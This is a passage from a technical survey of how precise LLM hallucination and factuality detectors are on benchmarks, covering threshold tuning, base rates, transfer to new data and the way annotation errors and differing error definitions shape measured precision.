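| Precision at 90% recall | 64% | 74% | 74% | 41% |

The detector's precision is highest on Meditron and PMC-LLaMA because those models make more mistakes. Vankadaru and colleagues conclude that the detector works best on these models, but at 50% recall, the ratio of recall to false positive rate is 5.3 for Llama-3.1 and 2.4 for PMC-LLaMA. If Llama-3.1 were wrong as often as PMC-LLaMA, the detector's precision on it at the same operating point would be about 88%.

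Mixing question sets also inflates the results. Meditron was wrong on 73% of the exam questions but on fewer than 10% of the PubMedQA questions. Flagging every exam answer and no others would catch 95% of its errors at 73% precision, without using any activations. The classifier is barely better, with 74% precision at 90% recall. For Llama-3.1, the same shortcut gives only 27% precision at 93% recall, so its classifier must be detecting something more than question type.

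### A minimum precision

Some developers set a minimum precision and pick the best threshold that meets it. In *HALT-RAG*, Goswami and Kurra (2025) maximised F1 while keeping precision at 70% or higher. Their detector combines two entailment models with simple measures of word overlap, and recalibrates the result. They tested it on HaluEval, a benchmark of generated and human-annotated errors.

| Task | Threshold | Precision | Recall | F1 |
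|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | 0.377 | 71% | 85% | 0.776 |
| Question answering | 0.395 | 98% | 97% | 0.979 |
| Dialogue | 0.421 | 71% | 78% | 0.739 |

The F1 theorem predicts a threshold of half the F1, and these thresholds fit it fairly well. For summarization, the predicted threshold is 0.388 and the actual one is 0.377. For dialogue, the prediction is 0.370, and the precision floor probably pushed the threshold up to 0.421, since precision is only just above 70%. The question-answering threshold is further from the predicted 0.489, but the detector separates the groups so well that few items score in between, so the exact threshold has little effect.

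The reported accuracy, precision and recall imply that half of the items in each task are errors. Flagging everything would then give an F1 of 0.67, so the summarization and dialogue results are a modest improvement on that baseline. The 70% floor also depends on this mix. With the same recall and false positive rate, summarization precision would be 51% at a base rate of 30%, like that in Niu and colleagues' news summaries, and 22% at a base rate of 10%.

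Goswami and Kurra increased precision further by letting the detector abstain on the roughly 10% of items where its confidence was lowest. Precision rose from 71% to 80% on summarization and from 71% to 78% on dialogue, but the items set aside still have to be handled some other way.

A precision floor may be higher than the detector can reach at any threshold. It may also be hard to verify when the validation data contain few flags, because the precision estimate then has a large sampling error. Conformal methods account for this error and choose thresholds with a statistical guarantee.

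### Thresholds on new data

*HalluScan* tested whether a threshold tuned for F1 on one kind of question works on another, and averaged the results over six detectors. The last row adds the baseline from the formula above.

| Threshold tuned on | F1 on ARC-Challenge (2.5% wrong) | F1 on Natural Questions (74% wrong) | F1 on TruthfulQA (93% wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
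| Natural Questions | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| No detector, flag everything | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

Thresholds moved between Natural Questions and TruthfulQA get F1 scores of 0.82 and 0.85, which are worse than the scores from flagging everything. The scores are high because of the base rates, so they don't show that the thresholds transfer well. Thresholds moved to or from ARC-Challenge do badly, as the F1 theorem would predict for such different base rates, though the ARC-Challenge column is based on only five wrong answers.

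Thresholds can transfer better when the new data resemble the data used to choose them. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) found that thresholds for individual claims transferred well between two datasets of long answers. Many of their scores measure how strongly other sampled answers to the same prompt support a claim. Such a score means much the same thing on any topic, which may be why the thresholds transferred.

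If only the threshold is wrong, a few hundred labelled examples from the new data can fix it. Retuning doesn't help if the detector no longer ranks errors above correct items. Vankadaru and colleagues trained a classifier for BioMistral on the artificially generated part of PubMedQA. Its AUROC was 0.95 on that data but 0.47 on medical licensing questions, slightly worse than guessing. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) also found below-chance transfer for detectors based on selected neurons and concluded that each new domain needs its own labels and a retrained classifier. Changing the language model can be just as damaging. In a pilot study for *CHORD* (2026), three detectors trained on the hidden states of one model fell to near-random performance on two other models of similar size.

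Some detectors avoid these failures. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) used six sources of questions to test detectors that rely on a model's attention patterns. RAUQ and INTRYGUE transferred between sources, but detectors that used labels from one source to pick particular attention heads or a layer did not, and labels from more sources helped little. With only 138 to 166 test examples per source, small differences between detectors are not meaningful, but it makes sense that a detector with fewer parts fitted to one dataset would lose less performance on another.

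### Judges that answer only yes or no

These rules all need a graded score, so a developer using a yes-or-no judge must first get one from it. Asking for a rating changes the judge's behaviour as well as its output format, and can make it less accurate. In Tang and colleagues' single-threshold results, a ChatGPT judge answering yes or no had a balanced accuracy of 62.7% on XSum summaries. Prompts that asked for ratings from 0 to 100 and from 1 to 5 gave 54.9% and 57.8%, respectively. Those results are from an early version of ChatGPT, and the prompts also differed in other ways.

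Gulati and Wunder ranked answers by the token probability of "yes", which avoids this problem because the question stays the same. GenAudit, a fact-checking tool, similarly makes span marking adjustable by altering probabilities during decoding.

A third option is to run the judge several times and count the votes. Five runs give six possible scores. Suppose the judge flags each error 80% of the time and each correct statement 20% of the time, and its mistakes are independent across runs. With one run, the ratio of recall to false positive rate is 4. If all five runs must agree, recall falls to 33% and the false positive rate to 0.03%, so the ratio is about 1,000.

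Mistakes are rarely that independent. Suppose the judge flags a tenth of the correct statements every time, perhaps because they need background knowledge, and only the rest of its false alarms are random. The false positive rate for one run is still 20%, but it can't fall below 10% however many votes the developer requires. Requiring three of five votes raises the ratio of the true positive rate to the false positive rate to 8.5. Requiring all five lowers it to 3.3, worse than a single run, because the stricter rule misses more real errors while the repeated false alarms remain.

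Tuning the threshold can raise the precision of recent models, but it lowers their recall. *Towards Cost-Efficient Video Dataset Construction with Large Language Models* (2026) used language models to decide from metadata which of 1,047 videos to keep, so the positive class is a relevant video rather than a factual error. A threshold of 0.5 on each model's score matched its own keep-or-discard decision. Tuning the threshold raised precision from 20% to 29% for both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, while recall fell from 94% to 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 84% to 53% for GPT-5.2.

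## How precise detectors are on benchmarks

On public benchmarks, the precision of factuality detectors ranges from about 3% to more than 99%. Part of that range comes from differences in how common errors are, and most of the rest comes from how often a detector flags correct text. That rate varies with the detector's training data, how the errors got into the benchmark, and how easy the statements are to check.

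### Detectors that reproduce their training data

Huang and Lane built SHAM-Bench from nine test sets with human-marked errors. Its 6,461 texts cover six tasks: open questions, questions about a given passage, descriptions of structured data, biographies, summaries and translations. The table shows how two fine-tuned taggers and a prompted judge performed on six of the test sets. Each cell gives precision, then recall, both counted in words.

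| Test set | Wrong words | PsiloQA tagger | RAGTruth tagger | GPT-5-mini with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth summaries | 3% | 0.03 / 0.22 | 0.85 / 0.84 | 0.55 / 0.56 |
| RAGTruth answers | 4% | 0.05 / 0.17 | 0.87 / 0.87 | 0.61 / 0.62 |
| FaithBench summaries | 15% | 0.16 / 0.62 | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.51 / 0.36 |
| HalluEntity biographies | 23% | 0.24 / 0.99 | 0.39 / 0.41 | 0.49 / 0.64 |
| Mu-SHROOM answers | 33% | 0.46 / 0.92 | 0.37 / 0.76 | 0.55 / 0.94 |
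| Zhou summaries | 47% | 0.47 / 0.89 | 0.40 / 0.42 | 0.55 / 0.61 |

These scores are averages over texts. The results imply that an error-free text scores 1 on both measures if the detector marks nothing in it and 0 if it marks anything.

The PsiloQA tagger was trained on answers of which 96% contain errors. In five of the six rows, its precision is close to the share of wrong words, which is the precision it would get by marking every word as wrong. Niu and colleagues trained the RAGTruth tagger on their own corpus, whose texts contain few wrong words. It does well on RAGTruth's test texts but has a recall of only 0.32 and 0.42 on the other two sets of summaries.

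Huang and Lane compared the share of words that each tagger marked as errors with the share labelled as errors in its training and test data. On every set of summaries, each tagger marked words at close to the rate in its training data, which was low for RAGTruth and high for PsiloQA, however many errors the summaries contained. This doesn't prove that the error rate alone is responsible, because the two training sets also differ in subject and in labelling (people marked the errors in RAGTruth, and GPT-4o marked those in PsiloQA). Retraining one tagger on similar texts at several error rates would be a cleaner test.

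In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) tested other detectors on RAGTruth's answers, and their results imply that only about 18% of the test answers contain an error. A detector that marked nothing would therefore score about 0.82 on answers in SHAM-Bench, only slightly below the RAGTruth tagger's 0.87.

Letting a prompted judge reason before it answers removes many false alarms. On error-free texts, reasoning raised the average F1 of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, from 0.13 to 0.67. By the scoring rule above, this means it marked something in 87% of those texts without reasoning and in 33% with it. Reasoning also raised GPT-5-mini's precision on eight of the nine test sets and left it unchanged on the ninth. The largest gain was on descriptions of structured data, from 0.27 to 0.51. Recall also rose there, from 0.58 to 0.64, so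 the gain in precision did not come just from marking less.

With reasoning, Qwen3-4B's precision fell on four test sets, including the three with the most wrong words. Its gains were largest on RAGTruth, where a judge can earn much of its score by marking nothing in error-free texts.

### Planted and natural errors

Many benchmarks contain planted errors, usually made by telling a language model to write a wrong answer. GPT-3.5 wrote HaluEval's wrong answers this way, and Goswami and Kurra's detector reached 98% precision on HaluEval's question-answering task. Chen and colleagues compared HaluEval with RAGTruth and their own benchmark, TRIVIA+, which both contain errors that models made without being told to. TRIVIA+ has 3,224 answers from three models, with source passages of up to 94,000 characters. To get more errors for the same annotation effort, Chen and colleagues chose questions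 on which one model's answer shared few words with the reference answer. About 35% of the answers in TRIVIA+ contain an error.

The table gives precision, recall and r/f (the ratio of recall to false positive rate). SelfCheckGPT samples several answers and measures how much they disagree.

| Detector | HaluEval (planted, 50% errors) | RAGTruth answers (natural, 18%) | TRIVIA+ (natural, 35%) |
|---|---|---|---|
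| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 99.9%, 99%, r/f about 1,000 | 64%, 70%, r/f 8.2 | 58%, 77%, r/f 2.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | 78%, 87%, r/f 3.6 | 48%, 86%, r/f 4.2 | 60%, 82%, r/f 2.8 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88%, 86%, r/f 7.3 | 21%, 92%, r/f 1.2 | 63%, 73%, r/f 3.2 |

The fine-tuned model's F1 is 99.6% on planted errors, 67% on RAGTruth and 66% on TRIVIA+. The real gap may be wider, because Chen and colleagues chose the thresholds for this model and for SelfCheckGPT on the test data. They say the gap arises because planted errors look different from correct answers. When they plotted numerical representations of the answers, HaluEval's wrong answers were separate from its correct ones, while natural errors were mixed in with correct answers. A model trained on HaluEval can learn to recognise how GPT-3.5 writes a deliberately wrong answer, without checking any facts.

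The judge's results support this explanation. It had no training examples to learn that style from, and its r/f is about the same on HaluEval and RAGTruth. Its precision falls from 78% on HaluEval to 48% on RAGTruth entirely because RAGTruth has a lower base rate of errors. If half of the RAGTruth answers contained errors, its precision there would be about 81%.

Attempts to improve the judge's prompt with labelled examples mostly made the judge flag more. Chen and colleagues added three examples the judge had got wrong, then ran the prompt through Anthropic's automatic prompt improver. On RAGTruth answers, the improver raised recall from 88% to 96% but cut precision from 49% to 37%.

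Long sources were harder for every detector. On TRIVIA+, the judge's F1 was 0.72 for sources of 1,000 to 5,000 characters and 0.62 for longer ones. The fine-tuned model's F1 fell further, from 0.70 to 0.50, perhaps because its training data left out the longest 16% of examples.

### Real conversations

TRIVIA+ takes its questions from research datasets, whereas *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) uses conversations that people had with 25 language models between April and August 2023. Its 800 labelled answers come from 400 conversations, and 31.4% of the answers contain errors. Most of the errors are factual, but about a third are answers that don't fit the request, such as a description of amphetamine in reply to a question about making it.

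Six open models then judged each answer with no source to check it against. Qwen3-32B had the best precision, 63%, with a recall of 65%. Gemma-3-27B found more errors, with a recall of 72%, but its precision was 54%. Mistral-7B had a precision of 62% but caught only 28% of the errors, which gave it an F1 of 38%, lower than the 48% it would get by flagging everything.

Majority votes among three or five models had precisions of 59% to 60%, lower than Qwen3-32B alone. Ren and colleagues conclude that the models tend to make the same mistakes. Showing the judge the previous exchange raised Qwen3-32B's precision to 68% but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's from 54% to 39%.

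None of these judges was a frontier model, so the results don't show what the best current models can do. A judge without a source has to rely on what it learned in training, which probably gives larger and newer models an advantage.

### GenAudit's 95% precision

The fact-checking tool GenAudit reads a document and one sentence of its summary, then lists the parts of the document that support the sentence and writes a corrected version of the sentence. Any word that the correction deletes or replaces counts as flagged. Krishna, Wallace and colleagues (*GENAUDIT*, 2024) trained the tool's model, Flan-UL2, on Wikipedia summaries that people had corrected with as few changes as possible.

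In GenAudit's main evaluation, eight language models summarised 30 news articles, 30 transcripts of medical visits and 30 Reddit posts. Annotators accepted or rejected each of GenAudit's edits, then corrected any errors it missed. About 4% of the words in the summaries were wrong, and GenAudit flagged 40% of them with a precision of 95%. In 10,000 words, it would catch about 160 of the 397 wrong words and flag about 8 correct ones, a false positive rate below 0.1%.

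Precision was at least 89% on summaries from seven of the eight models and 79% on those from Gemini-pro. Recall varied more, from 55% on news to 23% on Reddit posts.

This way of labelling probably raises GenAudit's measured precision. Annotators saw a plausible correction and had to find a reason to reject it. When they accepted an edit, the label covered exactly the words GenAudit had changed, so disagreement over where an error starts or ends could not lower its score. An annotator starting from an unmarked summary might have marked different words or missed the error.

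Two comparisons by Krishna and colleagues suggest that the effect is large. On held-out Wikipedia summaries that people had corrected independently, Flan-UL2 had a precision of 87%. Its precision rose to 95% on unfamiliar kinds of text, where precision more often drops. A similar model, Flan-T5-XL, also had 87% on the Wikipedia test, but only 74% when they scored it against the labels made from Flan-UL2's edits. GPT-4 fell from 64% on the first test to 29% on the second, partly because it rewrote text that needed no correction. Flan-T5-XL changed fewer words than Flan-UL2, so excessive rewriting is less likely to explain its lower score.

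The 95% figure is a useful estimate of what share of GenAudit's edits a reviewer will accept, but it is less reliable as a measure of how well the tool would match labels from people who hadn't seen its edits.

#### Trading precision for recall

Krishna and colleagues also wanted a version that misses fewer errors. Their method looks for words in the correction that the model was unsure about:

1. The model writes its usual correction of the sentence.
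2. The program finds the first token whose probability is at or below a threshold.
3. It replaces that token with the model's next most likely choice and lets the model finish the sentence again.
4. It keeps only the change at that position, discards any later differences and moves on to the next uncertain token.

A higher threshold produces more edits. Across the tested range, recall rose from about 40% to 60% while precision fell from 95% to 40%. In 10,000 words, the extra edits would catch about 80 more wrong words and flag about 350 more correct ones, so fewer than one in five of the additional flags would be right. Adding flags at random did much worse, cutting precision to 28% by the time recall reached 43%. Flagging every low-probability token also did worse than the editing method.

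The true false-alarm rate may be lower than reported. The annotators never saw the extra edits, so an error they had overlooked would count as a false alarm.

#### The user study

In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues chose four people from 23 candidates for their skill at finding errors in summaries of news articles. Participants had three minutes for each of the 96 summaries and used GenAudit for half of them. They found 62.2% of the wrong words without the tool and 79.4% with it, a statistically significant difference.

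The summaries contained errors planted by GPT-3.5, because its ordinary summaries had too few. Planted errors may be easier for the tool to find. The study also measured only recall, so it doesn't show how often participants accepted a wrong suggestion.

### Errors in code

Strong judges reach high precision on code, and the labelling method doesn't inflate their scores. *DELULU* (Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,951 pairs of code completions in seven programming languages. In each pair, one completion is correct and the other contains an error that Claude Sonnet planted, such as a method or software package that doesn't exist. The program had to run with the correct completion and fail with the expected type of error with the wrong one. Experts then reviewed every pair.

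Eight judges saw each completion separately and decided whether it was correct.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 94% | 1.8% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 97% | 91% | 3.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 87% | 1.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96% | 87% | 3.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93% | 84% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 89% | 85% | 10.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 86% | 80% | 13.1% |
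| GPT-4o-mini | 77% | 72% | 20.9% |

Every judge has lower recall than precision, which Erfanian and colleagues attribute mainly to gaps in the judges' knowledge of software packages. Claude Opus 4.5 judged both completions correctly in 98% of pairs with an undefined variable, which a reader can detect from the file alone. The figure was 83% for pairs with an invented package, which a reader can detect only with outside knowledge.

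The rule for selecting pairs also lowers recall, so recall might be higher on unselected code. A pair entered the benchmark only if at least one of four earlier judges accepted the wrong completion or at least two rejected the correct one. This favours errors that are hard to catch over correct code that is easy to mistake for an error.

If only 4% of completions were wrong, rather than half, Claude Opus 4.5's precision would be about 68% and GPT-4o-mini's about 12%.

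### Recent models and low base rates

In one test on real peer reviews, a stronger model was fairly precise even though errors were rare. *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 1,161 reviews of scientific papers, of which 20 (under 2%) contained a claim that the reviewed paper contradicted or didn't support. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 17 of the 20 and wrongly flagged about 0.3% of the others, or roughly three reviews, which gives a precision of about 85%.

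Lin and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on reviews with planted errors. It caught all 20 errors but flagged 22% of the correct reviews, about 250 of them, so its precision was only 7%. Someone who saw only recall would choose the fine-tuned model. The estimates for both detectors are rough because there were just 20 errors, but the difference in false alarms is far too large to be chance.

Progress looks slower on LLM-AggreFact, the collection of datasets that *MiniCheck* introduced. Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report in *GauntletScore* that their company's system reached a balanced accuracy of 79.5% in November 2026, level with the best single model. MiniCheck-FT5 scored about 75% in 2024, on one fewer dataset. Hobbs and Hinson also tested two commercial models separately, and each caught about 67% of unsupported claims and wrongly flagged about 11% of supported ones.

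One system accepts evidence against a claim only when two models agree. On a sample of 2,992 claims, this lowered the false positive rate by 2.7 percentage points and recall by 2.0 points compared with the system's strictest model.

The next table adjusts results from several benchmarks to a common base rate of 4%, assuming that recall and false positive rate do not change with the base rate.

| Detector and material | Unit | Recall | False positive rate | Precision at a 4% base rate |
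|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenAudit, summaries | word | 40% | 0.09% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, peer reviews | review | 85% | 0.3% | about 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, code | completion | 94% | 1.8% | 68% |
| Two commercial models, LLM-AggreFact | claim | 67% | 11% | 20% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, peer reviews | review | 100% | 22% | 16% |
| Qwen3-32B, real conversations | answer | 65% | 17% | 14% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, TRIVIA+ | answer | 82% | 29% | 11% |

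The units differ, so small differences in the last column mean little. Recall is almost unrelated to precision here. The detector with the lowest recall has the highest precision, and the one that catches every error ranks near the bottom in precision. False positive rates differ by a factor of more than 300 and largely determine the precision ranking.

Both the detector and the material affect the false positive rate. The peer-review test ran both detectors on the same reviews, so the difference in their rates comes from the models and their training. On LLM-AggreFact, the material matters more than the detector. The six best single models all score 59% to 61% in balanced accuracy on ExpertQA, a set of answers to specialists' questions, and 88% to 92% on REVEAL, which tests steps of reasoning.

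### Audits of flags in finance and medicine

Some researchers check a detector by having people review what it flagged. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026), reviewers agreed with an automated verifier on 188 of 200 claims it had marked as refuted, a precision of 94%. The paper is an unfinished draft with placeholders for some of its other audit results, so this figure deserves limited weight.

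*When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) describes a rule-based detector for errors in financial text whose precision depends on the type of error. For errors in the size of a figure, precision was 95% and recall 53%. For errors in qualitative statements, precision was 68% and recall 54%. Eight of the nine false alarms on qualitative statements were faithful paraphrases that matched one of the detector's patterns. Raising the threshold would not reliably remove such false alarms.

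Precision was much lower in a medical audit. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports an expert review of 606 flags on answers about heart disease. Only 284 of them (47%) were clear errors in the answers. Items that the verifier flagged in all four arms of the experiment were real errors 56% of the time, compared with 26% for items flagged in just one arm. A third of the items flagged in all four arms were mistakes by the verifier.

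The experts put 87 of the 606 flags in neither group. Of these, 50 involved differences between sources and 37 involved different versions of a guideline. Counting all 87 as errors would raise the verifier's precision from 47% to 61% without any change to its output.

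## How human labels limit measured precision

Precision is the share of a detector's flags that match the human labels, and those labels contain mistakes. When a detector flags a real error that the annotators overlooked, the flag counts as a false positive and lowers measured precision. Annotators also disagree about what an error is, so the same flag can count as correct on one benchmark and incorrect on another.

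### The label-error ceiling

Suppose annotators miss a fraction m of the real errors. A perfect detector flags every real error and nothing else, but only a fraction 1 − m of its flags match a label, so its measured precision is 1 − m. If annotators miss 15% of the real errors, its measured precision is 85%.

Suppose the annotators also label 1% of the correct statements as errors. The perfect detector doesn't flag these statements, so its precision stays at 85%, but each one counts as a missed error. The table shows the effect on 10,000 sentences, 400 of which contain real errors.

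| Labels | Flags that match a label | Apparent false alarms | Apparent misses | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 400 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 15% of errors missed | 340 | 60 | 0 | 85% | 100% |
| 15% of errors missed, 1% of correct sentences labelled as errors | 340 | 60 | 96 | 85% | 78% |

Raising the threshold doesn't help if the detector scores the 60 overlooked errors in the same range as the other 340, because it removes both kinds in proportion.

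For a detector with true precision p, and annotators who label a fraction e of the correct statements as errors,

measured precision = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)e

With m = 0.15 and e = 0.01, a measured precision of 60% corresponds to a true precision of about 70%.

The formula assumes that the annotators' mistakes are independent of which items the detector flags. People probably overlook subtle errors more often than obvious ones, so a detector that flags only obvious errors can score above 1 − m. A detector trained on the same annotators' labels can also score above 1 − m, because it learns to miss the same errors. In the table's second row, a detector that flagged only the 340 labelled errors would score 100% on both measures, higher than the perfect detector, even though it would miss 60 real errors.

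### How often annotators agree

Two annotators independently labelled each response in RAGTruth, and a third reviewed the cases where they differed considerably. Niu and colleagues report that the first two agreed on 91.8% of responses but only 78.8% of spans. Span agreement is probably lower partly because annotators can mark different words for the same error.

Agreement doesn't prove that a label is right, since two people who overlook the same error also agree. Chen and colleagues directly measured the accuracy of the 18 TRIVIA+ annotators after two rounds of training. Individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and when two agreed, they were right 89% of the time. The final labels combine up to six votes, so they should be more accurate. Agreement among three annotators was 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

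Expert annotators also disagree. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) used 11 annotators to label summaries, most of them specialists in hallucination detection. When they worked independently, their agreement on a similar scale was sometimes as low as 0. It rose substantially after they discussed their differences, which suggests that many of the first labels were oversights.

### Relabelling RAGTruth

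New labels for RAGTruth give a direct estimate of m. Blue Guardrails relabelled 408 RAGTruth answers and summaries to make RAGTruth++, and the number of spans marked wrong rose from 86 to 865. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later relabelled 2,675 responses from the RAGTruth test set for *RT4CHART*. A language model compared each response with its original label, and two of the researchers reviewed the 1,546 responses where the model disagreed with the annotators.

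The researchers found at least one error in 676 responses that the original annotators had marked as error-free. In total, they found 1.68 times as many responses with errors and 3.1 times as many wrong spans as the original annotators had. If the new labels are right and few of the original ones were removed, the original annotators missed about 40% of the responses with errors and two-thirds of the wrong spans. A perfect detector would then have a precision of only about 60% on the original response labels, and about a third of the spans it flagged would match an original span.

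LettuceDetect, the span tagger that Kovács and Recski trained on RAGTruth, has been scored on both sets of labels.

| Labels | Response precision | Response recall | Span precision | Span recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.4% | 78.1% | 64.9% | 54.0% |
| Relabelled | 90.7% | 54.5% | 72.7% | 29.4% |

The original scores are for the larger of LettuceDetect's two versions. Yu and colleagues don't specify which version they ran, but the smaller one scored slightly lower on the original labels, so precision rises and recall falls whichever version they ran. If LettuceDetect flagged roughly the same responses both times, about half of its apparent false alarms were real errors.

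On the original labels, LettuceDetect's response precision is well above the 60% that a perfect detector would get, probably because it learned from labels made in the same annotation project. The original labels therefore understated its precision by about 10 points and overstated its recall by about 24 points.

Some of the new labels correct clear mistakes. One source mentions 100 ill people, made up of 95 passengers and 5 crew, but the response says "100 passengers and 5 crew". Another response changes the name Joe Doe to John Doe. Other new labels depend on how strict the reader is. One source describes a country as the easiest place from which to enter another, and the response calls it a "common route".

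About a third of the 3,540 added spans are errors of number or logic, or details that the model supplied from prior knowledge. Most of the rest are generalizations that go beyond the source and inferences stated as fact. Even if only the first group counted as errors, the original annotators would have missed roughly 40% of the wrong spans.

These estimates may be rough because the language model decided which responses people would review, although a check of 70 responses it had not selected for review found over 98% of the labels correct. Yu and colleagues also propose a rival detector that uses a language model to check each claim. Its recall on the new labels is 92%, so it benefits from a strict standard that a language model helped to apply.

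### Relabelling a collection of benchmarks

Earlier comparisons on LLM-AggreFact mostly used its labels without questioning them. *Verify with Caution* assumes that the labels are highly accurate but names label error as a possible confounder. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) checked 1,749 examples from 14 datasets, 11 of them from LLM-AggreFact. They had already dropped about 42% of the candidates because the statements were too vague to verify on their own.

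They looked for bad labels in three steps:

1. Four language models judged every example and explained their reasoning.
2. When a model contradicted the human label, three further judges checked whether its reasoning was complete, coherent and faithful.
3. Two people reviewed each of the 344 examples where the reasoning passed all three checks.

Of the 344 disagreements between the models and the labels, only 68 were the models' mistakes. Another 117 were labelling errors (6.7% of all 1,749 examples), and 159 were ambiguous (9.1%). Seo and colleagues didn't manually inspect the other examples, and they warn against applying these rates to the full datasets.

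The corrections mostly went in the opposite direction from those in RAGTruth, because the original annotators had often labelled supported statements as errors. Such mistakes mainly lower a good detector's measured recall. After the researchers removed ambiguous examples and fixed wrong labels, the number of unsupported statements fell from about 870 to 693, while the number of supported ones rose slightly. Among the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, unsupported examples fell from 47 to 21.

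The next table shows macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported statements. MiniCheck 7B is a larger model from the same family as MiniCheck-FT5.

| Detector | Before corrections | Rank | After corrections | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 1 | 86.0 | 1 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 | 2 | 81.2 | 5 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 3 | 85.4 | 2 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 70.8 | 4 | 82.9 | 3 |
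| R1-distilled Llama 70B | 69.7 | 5 | 81.7 | 4 |

Four other models kept their ranks, and all nine scored higher. MiniCheck's fall could mean that the bad labels had inflated its rank. The correction method could also have caused the fall. An example came up for correction only if a general-purpose language model disagreed with its label, which would favor models that reason in a similar way. Seo and colleagues excluded the four checking models from the comparison, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

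The scores on the ambiguous examples show how strong the selection was. The reasoning model o1 had a macro F1 of 9.4 on them, far below what random guessing would normally give. Seo and colleagues suggest that datasets differ in how they treat ambiguous cases. But each example was also selected because a capable model's answer had differed from the label, so other capable models' answers were likely to differ from it too.

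### Labelled spans that a judge missed

Huang and Lane examined label quality by looking at the labelled spans their judge missed. The judge, GPT-5-mini prompted with reasoning, marked at least part of 7,542 of the 10,066 labelled spans in SHAM-Bench and missed the other 2,524 entirely. They then had GPT-5.4 sort the missed spans by cause, and it attributed 64% to labelling errors, 14% to overgeneralization, 11% to unsupported details, 7% to misattribution and 3% to subjective language.

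If the 64% figure is right, about 1,600 labelled spans, or 16% of the total, were not errors that the judge should have caught. Removing them would raise the share of spans it found from 75% to 89%. However, nobody checked GPT-5.4's classification by hand, and GPT-5.4 may make the same mistakes as the judge. The "labelling error" category is also broad, covering duplicate spans, fragments and words that state no fact, as well as acceptable paraphrases that annotators marked as wrong.

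This analysis doesn't show how much bad labels lowered the judge's precision. Measuring that would require a similar review of the spans the judge marked but the annotators didn't.

### When the definition decides

Annotators who read carefully can still disagree about what counts as an error. Suppose the mayor of Eastmere did apologise to commuters, but the article doesn't mention it. If an error is anything the article doesn't support, two of the detector's three flags at a threshold of 0.3 are correct, and precision is 67%. Precision falls to 33% if only false statements count as errors, because the flag on the apology is then a false alarm.

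Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) found in *Hallucinated but Factual!* that much of the content summarization models add to their sources is true. In RAGTruth, the "implicit true" tag for such content covers 13.5% of all spans labelled wrong and 29% of those in answers to questions. If a detector flagged exactly the labelled spans in those answers, up to 29% of its flags would be false alarms for a user who cared only about false statements.

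Missing data causes a similar dispute. Some restaurant records in RAGTruth have empty fields, and models often write that the restaurant lacks the feature. Niu and colleagues label this as an error because an empty field doesn't mean "no". These cases make up 18% of the wrong spans in the restaurant descriptions, and 59% of the wrong spans in GPT-4's descriptions. If a developer's database does use empty fields to mean "no", a detector that follows this labeling rule would flag correct statements.

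Bao and colleagues chose labels that allow for disagreement about what counts as an error. An "unwanted" span is a clear error that the reader would not accept. A "benign" span clearly departs from the source, but world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it. A "questionable" span is one that reasonable people may judge differently. The share of summaries that count as wrong depends heavily on which of these labels are treated as errors.

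| Model that wrote the summaries | Unwanted only | Unwanted or questionable | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 66% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49% | 62% | 84% |

A detector that flags exactly the Claude summaries with any of the three labels has a precision of 100% under the widest definition, 75% if benign additions are acceptable and 59% if only unwanted spans count. Bao and colleagues use the middle definition to score detectors, so a harmless true addition is acceptable in FaithBench but an error in RAGTruth. Flagging one therefore lowers a detector's precision on FaithBench and raises it on RAGTruth.

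These shares are higher than in ordinary summaries because Bao and colleagues selected source passages where existing detectors had disagreed about the summaries. This selection also helps explain the detectors' low balanced accuracies, which were between 45% and 58%.

Ambiguity can also come from the text itself. Seo and colleagues give the example of a football article where whether a statement is supported depends on whether the reader may use outside knowledge that "Red Devils" and "United" are the same team. Other cases depend on whether rounding is allowed, such as a source with 1000.3 and a statement with 1000. Two of the best models, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with each other on 85% of the clear examples but only 69% of the ambiguous ones. Better annotators won't settle such cases unless the benchmark states a rule for them.

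### Whether rankings survive

Huang and Lane acknowledge that label quality varies across their datasets but expect the relative ranking of detectors to hold up overall. For precision, the formula above supports this expectation when label mistakes are random. Measured precision rises steadily with true precision, so the mistakes shrink the gaps between detectors without changing their order, apart from sampling error. With m = 0.15 and e = 0.01, a true gap of 10 points shrinks to 8.4. The order of F1 scores may change, because label mistakes also affect measured recall.

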